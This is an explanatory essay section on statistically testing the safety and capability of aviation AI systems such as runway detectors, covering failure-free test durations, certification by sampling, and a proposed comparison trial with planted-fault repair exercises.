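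## How to test a claim of safety and equal capability

Intelligent Artifacts could answer much of the doubt about GAIuS by entering it in a fair test against a good neural network. A few thousand cases are enough to compare how often two systems get the right answer. Showing that either one is safe enough for an aircraft's most critical functions takes far longer, and testing alone is usually not enough.

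### How long a failure-free test has to run

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester who wants to show that the true rate is below λ has to continue until a system that bad would almost certainly have failed. If the tester accepts a risk α of being misled, the requirement is:

```
e^(−λ × T) ≤ α
T ≥ ln(1/α) / λ
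```

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the test must last for three divided by the claimed rate. Testing a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours, or about four months. Testing a claim of less than one per billion hours takes three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. If the system fails once during that test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. For a system that acts on separate occasions, such as landings, the same formula gives the number of occasions to test.

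The formula assumes that each kind of input turns up as often in the test as in service, that failures are independent and their rate is constant, that nobody changes the system during the test, and that somebody notices every failure.

This calculation is not specific to neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied similar reasoning to ordinary programs. Their example is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which averages one failure in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. The exception is a system that acts rarely and that testers can run quickly. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls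 to 16 days. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so tests at that speed would not shorten the wait.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argue that if a system completes a test without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should give it an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, its chance of running another million hours without failure is about one in a thousand.

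Repairing faults as they appear does not avoid the limit, because the first to appear are usually those that cause errors most often. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also quote an early version of DO-178, which set no numerical target for software errors because no available method gave results that were trustworthy enough.

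### Failure rates without randomness

A deterministic program can have a failure rate in use, because the weather, the sensors and other traffic give it inputs that vary unpredictably, and it fails whenever an input triggers a fault. A vendor might object that a program is either correct or incorrect, and so has no failure rate. Butler and Finelli accept this only about the program by itself.

The toy fire alarm violates its specification at certain readings, and if a hold reaches them once in 10,000 flight hours, the alarm fails once in 10,000 flight hours. The five-line program would also have a failure rate if someone had typed 85 instead of 80, and the rate would depend on how often a hold with little smoke reached a temperature between 80 and 85 degrees. The three-billion-hour requirement therefore applies to a rule engine or GAIuS as much as to a neural network, unless the developers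 have other evidence.

### What structure, proof and experience can add

Engineers often build a reliable system from less reliable parts. For example, three teams might write the same program separately, and the aircraft would follow the output that most versions agree on. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and the errors are independent, at least two versions are wrong together about three times in a trillion runs.

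However, programmers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder for everyone. For instance, a runway half hidden by glare is hard for both a neural network and a rule-based system that uses the same camera.

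Testers may not detect shared failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no shared failures, and an engineer who concluded that the versions fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability more than 300-fold.

A proof can rule out a whole class of failures. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) treats proofs as evidence that software is free of faults, which differs from evidence that it has a particular low failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a monitor has no faults, and thinks a faulty one would fail once in 10,000 uses. The chance of failure on the next use is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or one in a million. The 1 per cent of doubt has to cover mistakes in both the specification and the proof.

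A company's record is only limited evidence that its next system will be ultra-reliable. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems out of ten, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the formula in the 1993 paper gives an 11/12, or 92 per cent, chance that the eleventh will also be ultra-reliable.

Assessors can combine earlier evidence with test results, but the result depends heavily on their initial assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many uses a program must handle before an assessor can be 99 per cent sure that it will handle the next 46 without failing.

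| Starting assumption | Uses needed with no failures | Uses needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure probability is equally likely | 4,602 | 9,229 |
| The worst case consistent with three broad ranges | 46,861 | 52,320 |

They also warn against restarting the count after repairing a fault. It is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair made no difference.

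Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, but according to the 2011 article, the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are correct. Regulators can also require designs that account for the limits of testing. British nuclear guidance from 1991 did not allow plants to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 uses, so a plant that needed better protection also needed a separate safety system.

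### A statistical certificate for a neural network

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certification framework based on sampling. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens, that the system must withstand. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, because it is a judgement about acceptable harm that engineers cannot make alone. In the second stage, testers estimate the system's failure probability and add a margin for statistical error. The system passes if the total is below the authority's limit.

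The estimate comes from two existing tools. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) demonstrate the first on a small photograph. They made 10,000 slightly altered copies and, for each one, recorded the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. These confidence scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. They count a mistake as serious if the confidence exceeds 0.6, which is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 4 per cent of altered copies would produce a serious mistake.

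The second tool, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), repeats the calculation for many images of one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, the formula that bounds a network's error rate from a test set. Suppose the rate of serious mistakes averages 0.1 per cent over 100 runway images. If an image's result could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is √(3/200), or about 12 percentage points, so the tool can certify only that the rate is below about 12 per cent. With 10,000 images and the same average, the bound falls to about 1.3 per cent. Levy and colleagues get smaller margins by assuming that the results stay within five standard deviations of their average.

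The method needs the network's confidence scores but not its weights, so a regulator could apply it to a symbolic system that reports similar scores. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes.

Accuracy of that kind is far from one failure in a billion, the limit that Levy and Perl propose for a car's emergency braking. At 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require about two billion billion images, even if the estimated failure rate were zero. Simply counting failures and finding none would require fewer than five billion images at the same confidence. The limit is a rate per hour of driving, but Levy and Perl compare it directly with a probability per altered image, even though a camera taking ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour.

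The bell curve is another weak point, because a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average and a thousand samples seldom reach much beyond three. The tool also skips any image the network already gets wrong, so a pedestrian the network misses in the original photograph does not count against the certificate. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report neither a sample size nor a measured failure rate.

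### Testing in summer and flying in winter

The main objection to any such certificate is that conditions in service may differ from those in the test. Suppose a runway detector fails on one approach in 100 when the sun is low and on one in 100,000 otherwise. If the sun is low on 1 per cent of approaches in a summer test, the overall rate is about 11 failures in 100,000. If it is low on 10 per cent of approaches in winter, the rate is about 101 in 100,000. The same detector fails about nine times as often in winter, as would a deterministic system with the same weakness. Levy and Perl accept that a material change in conditions invalidates the certificate.

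Evidence from the old conditions can still replace some testing in the new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, if an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car moved from summer to winter, an assessor could seldom justify that much confidence and would have to repeat most of the testing.

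### A runway test for three systems

Testers can avoid some of these problems by setting the task and conditions of a comparison before anyone sees the results. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

For runway detection, the operational design domain could be hard-surfaced runways in daylight and clear weather, as it was for Daedalean. On each approach, the system must report the runway's position to within a stated tolerance or warn that it cannot. A dangerous failure is a wrong position that lasts for more than a second without a warning. An unnecessary warning is also a failure, but testers should record it separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*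 (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which merge false alarms and misses can make unreliable software look safe, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

The test would compare the deterministic candidate, a strong neural network, and a hybrid that checks the network's answer against written rules and a runway map. Independent experts should choose the network so that the vendor cannot pick a weak one. Each developer would get the same training images and the same time to tune its system, then hand over a fixed version. Testers with no stake in the result would hold the test images.

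The test should use recorded landing approaches, so that every system gets the same images and its output can be checked against a survey of the runway. Because no system steers the aircraft, the test also avoids a problem with live tests of safety monitors. Once a monitor has braked a car, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened without braking.

Testers need one set of approaches that matches the mix of conditions expected in service and another that concentrates on difficult conditions. Pagetti describes a company's drone photographs that were biased in their backgrounds and in where the drone appeared. One remedy was to spread the drones evenly across the image. An even spread helps expose weaknesses, but testers can estimate the failure rate in normal use only from the set with realistic proportions.

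The following sample sizes and pass marks are a proposal for a trial in which a pilot watches the system.

| Measure | Sample | Pass mark for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures in normal use | 6,300 approaches | At most 2 |
| Dangerous failures in five difficult conditions, such as low sun | 630 approaches in each | At most 2 in each |
| Correct positions, compared with the network | The same 6,300 approaches | Less than 1 percentage point behind, with 95% confidence |
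| Behaviour outside the domain, such as at dusk or in snow | 630 approaches | At most 2 dangerous failures |
| Deliberate attacks, such as false runway markings | 200 hours by the same team on each system | No more successful attacks than on the network |
| Running time on the aircraft's computer | Calculated worst case | Under 100 milliseconds per image |
| Repair time | 60 planted faults | Median no longer than for the network |

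Meeting the first pass mark shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that dangerous failures occur on fewer than one approach in 1,000. A run of 3,000 approaches without a failure would show the same, but a good system that fails on average once in 10,000 approaches would have about a 26 per cent chance of failing that test. With 6,300 approaches and two failures allowed, the same system would have a 97 per cent chance of passing. A rate of one dangerous failure in 1,000 approaches is still far too high for landing without a pilot.

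To compare capability, the testers count the approaches on which only one of the two systems is right. Suppose the network alone is right on 142 approaches and the candidate alone is right on 110. The candidate is behind by 32 approaches, or 0.5 points. The statistical margin is 1.645 × √(142 + 110) / 6,300, or about 0.4 points, so the true gap is probably no more than 0.9 points and the candidate passes.

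Approaches to the same runway resemble one another, so the testers should use many runways and widen the margins where results cluster. They would need about 13,000 approaches in all, including 3,000 for checking repairs, compared with about twenty in Daedalean's flights for the FAA. To collect that many, they would probably have to put cameras on aircraft already in service.

The attacks do not measure a failure rate, because the attackers choose their inputs. If they find no dangerous input, that does not show that none exists. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that developers need ways to estimate how often catastrophic inputs occur, even when those inputs are too rare to find.

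### Can outside engineers understand and repair it?

The candidate's transparency must also prove useful to people who did not build the system. In the first exercise, 20 engineers could get the full model, its documentation and any tools for reading it, while another 20 get only 1,000 past images with the system's outputs. The second group is necessary because people can learn to predict a system from experience without understanding how it works.

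Each engineer would then predict whether the system gets the position right on each of 100 new images. The testers would choose images so that the system is right on half of them, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Passing the test would require the engineers with the full model to average at least 80 per cent and beat the others by at least 10 points. If individual scores vary by about 8 points, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of even 5 points between the group averages.

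In the second exercise, the testers would make 80 copies of each system and plant a fault in 60 of them. They would define a fault by its effect, such as treating a wet taxiway as a runway, and could plant it by changing a rule, a stored record or the training labels. Two outside engineers would have two days to find and repair any fault in a copy, without knowing whether it had one. The testers would use the 20 unaltered copies to identify engineers who report faults in every copy.

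A repair counts only if the fault is gone and the new version causes no new dangerous failures on 3,000 approaches that the engineers have never seen. By the rule of three, passing shows with 95 per cent confidence that the repair adds fewer than one dangerous failure in 1,000 approaches. This test would have caught the bad repair to the fire alarm that copies past records.

The pass mark is 54 clean repairs out of 60, with false reports on no more than two of the sound copies. Fifty-four is the lowest score that shows a true success rate above 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The engineers should also repair at least ten more faults in the candidate than in the neural network, because a candidate might be readable but no easier to maintain. When repairing the network, they may retrain it and use the best tools for interpreting neurons.

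### Which results would support each side

A candidate must pass every test, including the capability comparison, to support the case for replacement. If it passes the safety and transparency tests but is five points less accurate, an airline might still prefer it where the pilot can easily take over. But the vendor could no longer claim that transparency involves no loss of capability.

The case for certifying networks on their own terms would require the network to meet the same limits on dangerous failures as the candidate, including in difficult conditions and outside the domain. The case would be stronger if engineers also repaired the network as reliably as they repaired the candidate. If the network passed in normal use but reported wrong positions with high confidence in snow, that would support the complaint that a good average can hide dangerous weaknesses.

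The case for the hybrid would be strongest if it met the limits when the network alone did not, without giving so many warnings that pilots stopped using it. The testers should also count how often the rules approve the network's wrong answers. If the rules approve most of these, the two parts share a weakness. If all three systems fail, pilots should continue to find the runway without them.

Researchers and companies have done parts of this test on other tasks. Researchers have published accuracy scores for Tsetlin machines and logic circuits on small photographs, Waymo has a long record on public roads, and experiments with apartment prices have measured whether people can predict a readable model's output. Anthropic's auditors have looked for behaviours that further training had added to a language model, which resembles the search for planted faults. These studies used different systems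 and tasks, so nobody can combine their results into a verdict on runway detection.

The planted faults would be a cheap place for Intelligent Artifacts to start, because it could use images it already has.
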